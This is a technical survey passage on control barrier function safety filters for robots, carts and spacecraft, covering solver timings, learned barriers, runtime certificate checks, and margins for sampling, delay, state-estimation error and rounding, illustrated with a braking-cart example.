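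Two or more barriers acting on several actuators usually require a quadratic program, which minimises the squared distance to p subject to linear inequalities. General-purpose solvers repeat an approximation step until the error falls below a tolerance. Autenrieb and colleagues point out that this gives no advance bound on the number of steps. When such a solver stops without a solution, it can also be unclear whether one exists.

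In some of these cases, a closed-form solution can replace the solver. Such solutions were already known for one or two barriers, and *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) extends them to any number. It divides the states into regions according to which conditions hold with equality at the solution, and gives a formula for each region. It assumes that a solution exists everywhere and that the conditions holding with equality are linearly independent. With six barriers and three thrusters, at most three conditions can then hold with equality at once, so there are up to 42 possible combinations.

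*A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024) merges several barriers and the actuator limits into one function with a soft minimum. A common soft minimum is −(1/ρ) ln Σ exp(−ρBᵢ), which is smooth and never larger than the smallest Bᵢ. The filter then has only one condition to enforce and can be computed in closed form. But the merged function needs its own proof, even if each barrier has already been proved separately.

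### The arithmetic of one step

The network, the solver and the processor determine whether a step takes microseconds and whether it always takes the same time. A network with 6 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 neurons and one output needs 6 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 = 67,328 multiplications to compute B. Backpropagation needs about as many again for the gradient. With additions and tanh activations included, Kamaldar's formulas give about 271,000 operations for B and its gradient.

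A processor that completes a billion operations per second needs about 0.27 ms for this, and a small microcontroller that completes 50 million needs more than 5 ms. The number of operations is the same at every state because the program runs through the same layers each time, but the running time can still vary a little. Kamaldar notes, for example, that the library routine for tanh takes longer for some arguments than others.

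Most networks with complete proofs are much smaller than this. A barrier network with four layers of eight neurons, for a spacecraft with a six-dimensional state, takes 248 multiplications to evaluate, and one with two layers of 64 neurons, for a cart-pole system, takes 4,416. Offline verification therefore limits the size of a certificate long before the online step does.

Kamaldar's compiler turns a trained barrier into C++ code for small processors. Standard training software allocates memory while it runs, which the MISRA C coding standard prohibits for safety-critical embedded programs, so the generated code uses fixed-size arrays. It computes derivatives with dual numbers, which have the form r + sε with ε² = 0. If the input is the state plus ε times a direction, the output is the function's value plus ε times its rate of change in that direction.

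For the cart at 20 m and 10 m/s, the uncontrolled motion has direction (−10, 0). Substituting d = 20 − 10ε and v = 10 into h = d − v²/8 gives 7.5 − 10ε, so h = 7.5 and ∇h·f = −10. For the direction of the action, we substitute d = 20 and v = 10 + ε. Then v² = 100 + 20ε and h = 7.5 − 2.5ε, so a = −2.5. The filter needs these three values, and the calculation gives them exactly.

This method needs one pass for the uncontrolled term and one for each actuator. With three actuators, the 256-256 network needs four passes and almost 1.1 million operations, compared with 271,000 for backpropagation. However, each pass can discard a layer as soon as it has computed the next, so its working memory does not grow with depth. This saves memory only in deeper networks. With two hidden layers of equal width, both methods use the same working memory in Kamaldar's implementations, about 4 KB for layers of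 256 neurons. The weights take up another 271 KB.

Kamaldar ran both methods on an ESP32-S3, a cheap microcontroller, with learned barriers for three nonlinear systems. Backpropagation with fixed arrays was faster than the separate dual-number passes in all three experiments. The work does not address certification, so these experiments show how fast the online step runs, not whether the barriers were valid.

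### Timings on flight hardware

Spacecraft are a demanding test for safety filters because their processors must withstand radiation and often lag years behind those on the ground. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, timed safety filters for a 12 kg spacecraft that inspects another one in orbit. A trained network with two layers of 256 neurons controls three thrusters, and the filter enforces six barriers that forbid a collision, keep the craft nearby, slow it as it approaches and limit its speed along each axis.

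The barriers are hand-written formulas. The one against collisions compares the craft's speed of approach with the highest speed from which the thrusters can stop it in the remaining distance. This is the cart's h written in terms of speed. The large network is the controller, and nobody had to verify it.

The following times are for a radiation-tolerant Unibap iX10 with a clock speed of up to 3.6 GHz, running C++ code. Each configuration ran on 10,000 test cases. The filters ran without the network and corrected random actions.

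| Component | Typical time | Longest observed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller network | 0.025 ms | 0.16 ms |
| Filter with explicit barriers | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms |
| Filter that simulates a backup manoeuvre in 2 steps of 10 s | 0.5 ms | 0.81 ms |
| The same in 20 steps of 1 s | 5.4–5.6 ms | 9.2 ms |
| Discrete-time filter with a nonlinear solver | 3.9–14.9 ms | 60 s (cut-off) |

The controller network requires about 70,000 multiplications, so the processor performed nearly 3 billion per second. At that rate, computing the value and gradient of a learned barrier of the same size would take an estimated 0.05 ms. This suggests that if a network replaced one hand-written barrier, the filter would still take hundreds of microseconds, well below a millisecond.

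The discrete-time filter is slow because its condition involves the next state, and a barrier usually depends nonlinearly on that state. In that case, the filter needs a nonlinear solver instead of a quadratic program to find the action. Typical searches seem acceptably fast, but in three of eight configurations at least one search hit the 60-second cut-off. A cart at 10 m/s would cover 600 m in 60 seconds. Much shorter computations can matter too, because an action may no longer be safe by the time the filter applies it, as Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026) note in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*.

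The typical times are interquartile means, which leave out the fastest and slowest quarters of the measurements. They are suitable for comparing processors, but not for judging whether a filter ever misses a deadline. In one discrete-time configuration, the interquartile mean was 8.8 ms and the ordinary mean was 317 ms. The longest observed time is more relevant, but it is not an upper bound, since 10,000 test cases correspond to only 17 minutes of operation at ten steps per second.

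Dunlap and colleagues also ran the filters in Python on three commercial Jetson boards. The explicit filter typically took 3 to 7 ms, including the time to receive and send messages. They conclude that every filter except the discrete-time one can run ten times per second on all the processors. But in one of at least 1,000 test cases on the Orin Nano board, the explicit filter took 148 ms, longer than the 100 ms available at that rate. Such a delay may not come from the filter's arithmetic, so engineers have to time the complete program on the machine that will run it.

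A barrier filter can run in flight on a very small processor. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022) describes a filter on a 10-gram microcontroller that kept a remotely piloted drone inside its permitted area at more than 100 km/h. The filter gets its barrier by simulating backup controllers, not from a learned network.

### Networks in place of the optimisation

Some earlier work replaced the optimisation itself with a network. *ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) built one that takes a car's state and proposed steering angle and outputs a safe angle. The car follows the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the front wheels as one wheel and the rear wheels as another, and ignores tyre slip. The task is to keep a minimum distance from a fixed obstacle.

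The barrier is a hand-designed formula with adjustable parameters. The tested version requires 4 m of distance when the car points directly away from the obstacle and 7.7 m when it points straight at it. The verification algorithm checks that a safe steering angle exists for every heading. This is much easier than verifying a learned barrier, because an earlier proof establishes that only the heading matters in the worst case.

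In the cases Ferlez and colleagues consider, the safe steering angles at each heading form an interval. They construct a ReLU network from straight lines that stay inside this interval, and the filter clips the proposed angle to the range the network gives. Both the barrier and the filter network have guarantees for the bicycle model.

They tested the filter in CARLA, a driving simulator with more realistic vehicle dynamics. A driving policy trained without obstacles hit an obstacle in 199 of 200 test drives without the filter and in one with it. They attribute the remaining collision to the difference between the bicycle model and the simulated car. When the policy was trained with obstacles, it hit the kerb in 30% of drives with the filter and 8% without it. The proof did not cover kerbs, because the specification listed only obstacles as unsafe.

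Didier, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks*, use a neural network to shorten a safety filter's calculation. The original filter plans 50 steps ahead at every control step and computes the smallest achievable violation of the state limits. As a function of the state, this smallest violation is a barrier function with the sign reversed. Didier and colleagues computed it offline at 10.9 million states and trained the network to predict it.

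Online, the filter computes only one step ahead. It still solves a small nonlinear optimisation problem, because the network's output at the next state depends nonlinearly on the action. On a desktop processor, the average computation time for a simulated car fell from 176.5 ms to between 3.0 and 5.3 ms. The theorem applies to the slower version, which takes 4.6 to 5.3 ms and whose optimisation problem always has a solution. The faster version uses a hand-tuned rule and has no such guarantee.

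Neither version has a verified network. The theorem shows that the car returns to a neighbourhood of the safe set if the network's error stays within a small enough bound everywhere in the domain. Didier and colleagues suggest estimating the bound from samples, which can miss the state where the error is largest. In their simulations, a poorly trained network did not bring the car back within its limits. Proving the bound would require the methods for whole regions, applied to the difference between the network and the solution of an optimisation problem instead of a formula.

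### Proving only the states ahead

Everything so far assumes someone has proved the certificate before the machine starts. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) instead check it during operation, only at states the machine could reach soon. They argue that most of the work in an offline proof concerns states the machine will never visit. A grid over the whole domain grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but a grid along a single path does not.

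The saving is smaller in practice because the future path depends on actions that are unavailable to the monitor, so the monitor has to cover every path that the allowed actions could produce. For instance, a cart at 10 m/s may travel anywhere from 10 to 30 m in the next two seconds. Henzinger and colleagues call the set of possible states a cone, and it widens as the monitor predicts further ahead.

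At every step, the monitor extends the cone up to a chosen horizon. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the check for that step ends. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where B = 0. For a ReLU barrier, this point lies in a region where B is linear, so the monitor can check the barrier's conditions there with linear inequalities. It then checks the neighbouring regions inside the cone. If it finds a violation, it issues a warning and can trigger a fail-safe, such as a switch to a backup controller.

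They tested the monitor on a satellite that approaches another one while staying within its line of sight. The model has six state variables and a control step of 0.1 s. They used SEEV, the piece-by-piece verifier of Zhang and colleagues, for the offline proofs. They ran the local checks on 323 simulated flights from random starting states, and the table gives average times per step. Where a network passed on some flights and failed on others, the table gives a separate average for each group.

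| Layers × neurons | Offline result | Offline time | Local check, 40 steps ahead | Local check, 200 steps ahead | Flights with violations, 200 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | Proved | 50 s | 2.5 ms | 4.1 ms | 0 |
| 4 × 8 | Proved | 253 s | 2.7 ms | 8.2 ms | 0 |
| 8 × 16 | None | Over 2 h | 2.8 and 6.2 ms | 4.0 and 7.8 ms | 164 |
| 16 × 16 | Refuted | 6 s | 3.1 and 6.5 ms | 4.4 and 8.9 ms | 181 |

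For the network with four layers of eight neurons, the offline proof took 253 s and each local check took 8.2 ms. After about 31,000 steps, or 51 minutes of flight, the local checks have used as much computing time as the proof. For the network with two layers, this happens after about 21 minutes. On computing time alone, the offline proof is the better choice for a satellite that operates past that point.

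In practice, the break-even point comes sooner because one offline proof serves every satellite with the same model and certificate. With ten satellites, it comes after about 5 minutes of flight each. The offline proof can also run on a workstation, where a slow overnight run does less harm than an interruption in flight. The local checks take up 8% of every control step on the satellite's own processor.

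In two hours, SEEV could neither prove nor refute the certificate for the network with eight layers of 16 neurons, but the local check still took only a few milliseconds per step. The check found violations on 5 flights with a horizon of 40 steps and on 164 with a horizon of 200, although the published figures account for only 306 of the 323 flights at the longer horizon. The certificate is therefore probably faulty. For the largest network, however, SEEV found a fault in 6 seconds, so an offline attempt is worthwhile even if a complete proof looks out of reach.

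An offline proof covers every state that is in both the certified set and the verified domain, as long as the machine matches the model. A successful local check covers only the states that the machine can reach within the horizon (20 s for 200 steps). The next check has to extend that guarantee, and it may fail.

For the local guarantee to have no gaps, each check must look two steps beyond the horizon and finish within one step. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a monitor with this timing warns before the machine reaches a state where the certificate's conditions fail. The theorem requires every check to finish in time, but their measurements are averages. They acknowledge that checks can take longer near the edge of the certified set, where the cone contains more pieces of the boundary. Each check also takes little computation because the satellite's model is linear. A nonlinear model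 would need a test that takes more computation on every piece.

A warning does not mean that the machine is about to become unsafe, since the violation may lie on a path that it will not take. The monitor also does not change the machine's actions, so a filter, or a controller trained together with the barrier, still has to choose actions that satisfy the barrier condition.

The horizon has to be long enough for the fail-safe to work. With 4 m/s² of guaranteed braking, a cart at 12 m/s needs 3 s to stop, so a monitor that looks only 1 s ahead may warn too late. Henzinger and colleagues concede that even a correct warning may not leave enough time if the machine is already close to leaving the certified set. Engineers who rely on local checks therefore need an offline argument that the fail-safe works from every state in which a warning can occur.

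## Sampling, delay, state estimates and rounding

Even with a perfect model, the deployed filter differs from the one in the proof. It acts only at intervals, its commands arrive late, it works from an estimate of the state, and its arithmetic has rounding errors. Each difference reduces the margin in the barrier condition by an amount engineers can calculate.

### Holding an action between samples

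In the proof, the barrier condition holds at every instant, but a real filter checks it only every T seconds, and the actuators hold the chosen action between checks. For the cart at 20 m and 10 m/s, with α(h) = h and no disturbance, h is 7.5 and the filter allows an acceleration of at most −1 m/s². After 0.1 s at −1 m/s², the cart is at 19.005 m and 9.9 m/s, where h = 6.754. Continuous enforcement would have kept h at or above 7.5e^(−0.1) = 6.786. The limit on how fast h may fall tightens as h falls, but the held action stays the same. By the end of the step, h is falling at 7.43 m/s, which exceeds the limit of 6.75 m/s.

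A shortfall of 3 cm is harmless with almost 7 m to spare, but the same effect can cause a crash near the wall. Suppose the cart is at rest 3 cm from the wall and the controller commands 5 m/s². At v = 0 the action has no immediate effect on h, so the filter allows any command. After 0.1 s the cart is moving at 0.5 m/s and has 5 mm left. It needs 25 mm to stop, so even under full braking it hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s. A filter that checked continuously would have cut the acceleration almost as soon as the cart moved.

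Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive a correction. Let η be the fastest rate at which B' can fall during a step, over all allowed actions and all states within reach, or zero if B' cannot fall. With the sign of B as used here, the filter enforces the following at each sample, for some γ no larger than 1/T:

B' ≥ −γB + ½Tη.

After τ seconds, B' has dropped by at most ητ, so B(τ) is at least B + τB' − ½ητ². Substituting the condition gives

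B(τ) ≥ (1 − γτ)B + ½ητ(T − τ).

Both terms are nonnegative for τ between 0 and T, so B stays nonnegative at and between samples.

While the cart holds an action u, h' = −v(1 + u/4) changes at the rate −u(1 + u/4). That rate is lowest at u = 5, at −11.25 m/s². With T = 0.1 s, the extra term is therefore 0.56 m/s. At 20 m and 10 m/s, the filter then brakes at 1.2 m/s² instead of 1 m/s².

Breeden and colleagues also give a cruder correction, which multiplies the distance the state can travel in one step by the Lipschitz constant of the barrier condition. Over the cart's verified domain, this correction is 7 m/s, and the filter would brake at 3.8 m/s². They compared the two corrections on a steered vehicle that avoids an obstacle and on a spacecraft that must not point an instrument at the sun. The table gives the smallest strip, in units of B, that each correction can close off along the edge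 of the certified set.

| Time step T | Vehicle, Lipschitz constants | Vehicle, bound on B'' | Spacecraft, Lipschitz constants | Spacecraft, bound on B'' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.54 | 0.013 | 2.0 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 s | 0.054 | 0.00013 | 0.20 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 s | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 | 0.020 | 0.0000013 |

Sampling ten times faster makes the strip ten times narrower if the correction uses Lipschitz constants, and a hundred times narrower if it uses a bound on the second derivative. In simulation, the vehicle got through a corridor 0.3 units wide only with the second-derivative correction.

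A correction can also leave the filter with no allowed action. When the cart is at rest, no action changes h', so the inequality becomes h ≥ 0.56 and fails whenever the cart is less than 56 cm from the wall. Breeden and colleagues prove that an action always exists if the original condition can be met with some fixed margin m throughout the certified set and T is small enough, in particular at most 2m/η. The cart's h has no such margin at v = 0.

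For the cart, it is better to calculate h at the end of the step for the action being checked. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) generalizes this into a condition with a margin for what happens between samples. If h must keep at least 90% of its value over each step, the cart standing 3 cm from the wall may accelerate at up to 0.53 m/s².

For a learned barrier, η depends on the network's curvature. Slope-limited networks such as those of Wei and colleagues come with a curvature bound, and bound propagation can provide one for other smooth networks. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU barriers, because their gradient jumps at the kinks. Engineers can instead verify a condition on the next state, as Clement and colleagues do, but this proof covers only the sampling instants unless they also bound the motion in between. Recorded trajectories likewise show only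 B's average rate of change between samples. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) bounds the difference between this average and the true rate of change.

### What a delay costs

Suppose the cart reaches h = 0 at 10 m/s while an earlier command of +2 m/s² is still in force. Then

h' = −10 − 10 × 2/4 = −15 m/s.

A delay of 100 ms before the brakes respond reduces h by about 1.5 m, compared with about 1.5 mm for a delay of 0.1 ms. If the brakes then slow the cart at only the guaranteed 4 m/s², the cart with the 100 ms delay hits the wall at 3.5 m/s.

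A faster filter is safer because the cart travels less far before it brakes. On the flight processor that Dunlap and colleagues tested, the longest time they observed for the explicit filter was 0.42 ms, during which the cart would travel 6 mm. During the 148 ms outlier on one of their commercial boards, it would travel 2.3 m. But the sensor, data link and actuator also add delay. If the brakes need 100 ms to build up pressure, a faster filter hardly helps. Computing in 0.1 ms doesn't help much either if the filter runs only ten times a second, since the need to brake can arise just after a sample and go undetected for almost 100 ms.

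The 15 m/s figure applies to a cart already on the edge of its certified set. At 20 m and 10 m/s, the same 100 ms delay lowers h from 7.5 to 6.0, and the filter still has room to correct. A CBF filter that has been braking progressively is therefore less affected by the delay than a switching filter that waits until the edge, but both have difficulty with obstacles that appear suddenly.

If the delay is known, the filter can use the commands already sent but not yet applied to predict the state at which its action will take effect, and check the condition there. If the delay varies, the engineers need a margin for the worst case. Under full acceleration, the cart's h falls at 2.25v, so a delay of up to 0.1 s at 12 m/s can reduce h by almost 2.8 m.

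*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) derives the certified set by simulating a backup controller that updates its action only at the sampling instants, so the certificate accounts for the hold between updates.

### Acting on an estimate of the state

A filter usually has only an estimate x̂ of the true state x, obtained from sensors or from a network that processes camera images. If the estimate can be wrong by up to e, the chosen action has to satisfy the barrier condition at every state within e of x̂.

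Write the left side of the condition as

c(x, u) = L_f B(x) + L_g B(x)u + α(B(x)).

Let ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ be Lipschitz constants of L_f B, L_g B and α(B). Between x̂ and x, these terms change by at most ℓ₁e, ℓ₂e‖u‖ and ℓ₃e, so c(x, u) is at least c(x̂, u) − e(ℓ₁ + ℓ₃ + ℓ₂‖u‖). It is therefore enough to enforce

c(x̂, u) ≥ e(ℓ₁ + ℓ₃ + ℓ₂‖u‖).

This is the measurement-robust condition from *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020). The margin grows with the size of the action because an error in L_g B has a larger effect when the action is larger. With several actuators, the filter must solve a second-order cone program, which takes more computation than a quadratic program but is still convex.

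For the cart, L_f h = −v and L_g h = −v/4, so ℓ₁ = 1 and ℓ₂ = 1/4. The gradient of h is (1, −v/4), whose length is at most √10 at speeds up to 12 m/s, so ℓ₃ is about 3.16. Let e be 0.2, where e bounds the Euclidean norm of the estimation error, with distance in metres and speed in m/s. The margin is then 0.83 + 0.05|u|, and at an estimated 20 m and 10 m/s the filter brakes at 1.36 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². Checking the worst state within e exactly would require 1.27 m/s². The Lipschitz constants add only 0.09 m/s² to this because h is not steep anywhere in this speed range. A network can be much steeper in one part of its domain than elsewhere, and a single constant for the whole domain then inflates the margin everywhere.

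Dean and colleagues rearrange the condition to find the largest error a given barrier tolerates at each state, but their formula puts no limit on u. For the cart at 10 m/s on the edge of its certified set, it gives a tolerance of 5, which falls to 0.23 when braking is limited to 5 m/s². They also model how a learned sensor's error shrinks with more training samples near a state, which implies that engineers should collect the most images where the tolerance is smallest.

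The researchers tested the method on a simulated Segway. One test subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured pitch angle, and another estimated position and pitch with a model trained on 800 camera images. In both tests, the Segway left the safe set under the ordinary CBF filter but stayed inside it under the measurement-robust one. The runs did not fully meet the theorem's assumptions. The researchers estimated the Lipschitz constants from slopes between grid points, which can miss the steepest slope, and in the camera test the largest error during the robust filter's run was 0.201, just above the assumed bound of 0.2.

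Later work tries to shrink the margin or reduce the computation it requires. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) shows that, for linear systems, a filter needs estimates of only the quantities in the safety condition, with a proven one-sided bound on their error. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) accounts for actuator limits, which the Segway formula omits. Its method keeps the state estimate inside a tightened set, which guarantees that the true state is safe, and the paper proves that a safe controller exists in that set.

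*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) trains a network to compute the margin, replacing a worst-case search at every step. In simulations of a planar vehicle and a 12-dimensional quadrotor, the learned version prevented collisions while being less conservative and using less computation. These results don't prove safety, so engineers who need a proof still have to verify the learned margin.

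The margins also add up. Suppose a slope changes the cart's acceleration by up to 1 m/s², the filter samples every 0.1 s and the estimation error is up to 0.2. Full braking at h = 0 only just offsets the slope, and the slope also raises the other two margins, to 0.75 m/s for sampling and 1.13 m/s for the estimate. With α(h) = h, the filter is guaranteed to find an allowed action only if the estimated h is at least 1.9 m. Below that, it must fall back on full braking, which is safe for an approaching cart whatever its exact state. A machine without such an action needs an offline proof that includes all of these margins.

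### Rounding in the filter

The proof concerns functions of real numbers, but the processor works with a limited number of digits. If rounding changes the computed value of c by at most ρ, the filter only has to require that the computed value be at least ρ instead of zero.

The size of ρ depends mainly on the word length. *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) used the FPTaylor tool to compute guaranteed bounds on the rounding error of a cruise controller, which are 0.146 with 16-bit floating-point numbers and 0.0000174 with 32-bit ones, assuming exact inputs. If the cart's acceleration were off by these amounts in m/s², h' at 10 m/s would change by up to 0.37 m/s with 16 bits and 0.00004 m/s with 32 bits. Rounding at 16 bits would thus have almost as large an effect as sampling every 0.1 s, while the effect at 32 bits would be negligible.

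Quantisation, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits, changes the function the network computes. The simplest remedy is to quantise the network before verifying it, so that ρ has to cover only rounding errors in the arithmetic.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend a proof to hardware code. They verify neural controllers, not learned barriers. They start with a control envelope, which specifies which actions are safe in each state, and a proof in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that control continuous motion. A barrier condition also defines a control envelope.

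Their simplest example is a robot at distance p from a wall that sets its speed v towards the wall once per cycle of length T. If the robot cannot reverse, a safe envelope is v ≥ 0 and Tv ≤ p. But at p = 0 the only allowed speed is zero, and any upward rounding error causes a collision. Letting the robot reverse fixes this, but slowing down earlier doesn't, because small errors can still carry the robot to the wall eventually.

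Teuber and colleagues formulate this as a game between a controller that picks actions and an opponent that picks errors within given bounds. An envelope is robust if the controller can always win. Their first theorem shows that this holds if, for every state in the proof's invariant set and every sensor error, some allowed action remains allowed under every output error. Their second theorem shows that a system with a particular network is safe for unlimited time if the network's own output passes this test in every such state. Both tests are statements about real numbers, so existing solvers and network verifiers can check them.

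The robot with T = 1 uses the controller v = M − 100/(p + 10). With M = 10, it stops exactly at the wall and has no tolerance for error. With M = 9.5, it is proven safe for errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured distance and the speed. At the wall, a measured distance of 0.25 gives v = −0.256, and a speed error of 0.25 raises that to −0.006, so the robot still moves away.

The final step is to generate fixed-point code whose rounding error stays within the proven bound. The tool Daisy computes worst-case errors and searches for the smallest word lengths that meet the bound. For the robot, a uniform 32-bit version has an error of at most 0.0000054 and takes 68 clock cycles. The proof allows an error of up to 0.25, so 17 bits are enough, which reduces the running time to 30 cycles.

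They applied the method to adaptive cruise control and to an aircraft collision-avoidance system:

| Network | Verification, exact arithmetic | Verification, with errors | Code generation | Word length if uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 32 bits |
| Cruise control, three fixed accelerations | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 32 bits |
| Collision avoidance, "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 42 bits |
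| Collision avoidance, "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 42 bits |

Mixing word lengths saved 2% to 6% of the bits in these networks, far less than it saved for the robot. The collision-avoidance result shows that 32 bits are not always enough for a guaranteed bound.

In the continuous cruise-control case, the published envelope failed the robustness test because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. The cart would have the same problem with b = 5. After the researchers revised the envelope, the network passed with an acceleration error of up to 1.0. When a network instead picks one of three accelerations, any rounding error near a decision boundary can change the choice. The proof has to show that the other choice is also safe wherever this happens. The same applies to a switching filter when V at the next state is close to zero.

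### Rounding in the verifier

Rounding also affects the verifier, which can accept a false certificate if it does not account for its own rounding errors. For B = 1 − |x| with weak actuators, bound propagation passed one region with a lower bound of exactly 0, where an error in the last digit can change whether the region passes. The usual protection is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

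Even then, the result applies to the network as a function of real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that such a verifier need not be sound for the deployed network. In floating point, the order of additions can change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add in different orders, and some vary the order from run to run. None of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested, including alpha-beta-CROWN's β-CROWN, covered every possible result.

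Their analysis also implies that interval bounds do cover the deployed network if the verifier follows the deployed code's exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules. This is easier for a small barrier network on a microcontroller, because the network can run as a fixed sequence of operations. Rounding errors in fixed-point arithmetic are also easy to bound.

Verifying the program code directly would avoid the mismatch, but current tools are not reliable enough. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 tasks, and no tool answered more than 375 correctly. Most of the other attempts ended in a timeout, a lack of memory, an error or "unknown". PeSCo wrongly declared a property true in at least 10 tasks, and this kind of mistake would let a faulty certificate pass verification.

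A proof log removes the need to trust the verifier. If a verifier finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by evaluating the network at that state. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), the log for a proof that no counterexample exists is a tree that records every case split. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction.

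For example, the cart's piecewise-linear barrier is B = d − 2v + 4 for speeds from 4 to 8 m/s, and the log has to contain a proof that no state with B ≥ 0 lies beyond the wall. A violating state would satisfy d − 2v + 4 ≥ 0, v − 4 ≥ 0 and −d ≥ 0. The checker only has to multiply these inequalities by 1, 2 and 1 and add them, which gives the false statement −4 ≥ 0.

If the multipliers are fractions, the checker can use exact arithmetic, so its result does not depend on the tolerances of the solver that found them. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time for each check grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that a contradiction in n variables needs at most n + 1 multipliers, or three for the cart.

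These logs cover linear constraints, so they apply to ReLU networks only on regions where the dynamics are also linear. For a tanh barrier or nonlinear dynamics, the checker must also verify the straight-line bounds, since these can be wrong, as the tanh line was in the first version of Vertovec and colleagues' paper. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses part of this problem with bound-propagation methods in the proof assistant Lean, including interval bounds with a proof of soundness. It treats outside solvers as untrusted and checks the bounds they export. Reimplementing alpha-beta-CROWN's full optimisation and branch-and-bound search inside Lean was still unfinished when the paper appeared in February 2026.

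## How certificates fail when the plant or the operating domain changes

A proved certificate guarantees that the plant stays in the certified set as long as it obeys a given model within given limits. If a vehicle's brakes wear until it no longer matches the model, the proof is still valid, but its guarantee no longer applies to that vehicle. Inspecting the proof, the network's weights and the filter's code again will not reveal a fault, because none of them has changed.

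The consequences depend on which premise fails. The cart's proof assumes brakes that deliver 5 m/s², a slope that adds at most 1 m/s², speeds up to 12 m/s and no obstacle except the wall. In each row of the table, one kind of premise fails.

| Premise that breaks | Example | What the filter computes | What happens | Visible in the filter's own data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | A heavy payload halves the response to every command | A feasible action, based on the old response | The cart slows at half the requested rate | Yes, after any braking or acceleration |
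| Actuator limits | Hot brakes deliver at most 3 m/s² | A feasible action, based on the old limit | Gentle braking works, hard braking falls short | Only after a request for more than 3 m/s² |
| Disturbances | A slope adds 2 m/s² | A margin half as large as necessary | Full braking slows the cart at only 3 m/s² | Yes, even while the cart coasts |
| Verified domain | The cart travels at 20 m/s | A value of B that no proof covers | Anything, including a collision | Yes, by comparing the state with the domain's limits |
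| Unsafe states | Someone parks a second cart 10 m before the wall | The correct distance to the wall | The cart hits the parked one | No, because h behaves exactly as proved |

In the first three rows, the evidence is a difference between predicted and measured motion. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test for such evidence statistically while the system runs.

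### Weakened brakes

Suppose the brakes overheat and deliver at most 3 m/s², while the proof needs 4. The cart is 12.5 m from the wall and approaches it at 10 m/s on a flat track. The filter computes h = 12.5 − 100/8 = 0 and, without the slope margin, requests braking at 4 m/s². Its feasibility test passes because the code still contains the old limit of 5. But the cart slows at only 3 m/s², so

h' = −10 + 10 × 3/4 = −2.5 m/s.

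According to the proof, this rate should be zero. The cart now needs 16.7 m to stop and reaches the wall at √(100 − 2 × 3 × 12.5) = 5 m/s.

As h falls below zero, the filter commands harder braking, which has no effect. After 0.85 s the required braking exceeds 5 m/s², and the feasibility test fails for the first time. By then the cart is 5.1 m from the wall, moving at 7.4 m/s, and needs 9.2 m to stop.

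If the brakes had weakened only to 4.5 m/s², the cart would have slowed at the requested 4 m/s² and come to rest just as it reached the wall. The certificate's margin of 1 m/s² covers this loss, but weakened brakes and a steep slope together could exceed it.

The kind of brake weakness also matters. Suppose the brakes deliver 90% of every request, which again gives a maximum of 4.5 m/s². A request for 4 m/s² then produces 3.6, and h falls at 1 m/s. The filter gradually requests more braking, but the cart still hits the wall at about 1.9 m/s. A safe action exists throughout the certified set, as the proof requires, but the filter brakes too weakly because it overestimates the deceleration each request will produce. With the slope margin, it would have requested 5 m/s² at the edge of the certified set, and the resulting 4.5 would have kept the cart safe.

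A fixed cap of 3 m/s² is harder to detect because the cart moves exactly as the model predicts until the filter requests more than 3 m/s². The request is 4(1 − h/v), which exceeds 3 when h drops below v/4. A cart with these brakes can stop only if d ≥ v²/6, or equivalently h ≥ v²/24. Above 6 m/s, v²/24 is larger than v/4, so if only the filter brakes the cart, a collision is already unavoidable when the fault first affects the motion. The filter with the slope margin requests 1 m/s² more, so its request exceeds 3 m/s² once h drops below v/2, which is early enough at any speed up to 12 m/s. On a flat track, it can still stop a cart that had enough room when the brakes failed, even though its proof no longer applies.

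### When safety degrades gradually

Small model errors often cause only small violations. Suppose the filter enforces B' ≥ −αB for the model, with α now a positive constant. If the model error is at most ε and the gradient of B is never longer than L, the error lowers B' by at most εL. The real plant therefore satisfies

B' ≥ −αB − εL.

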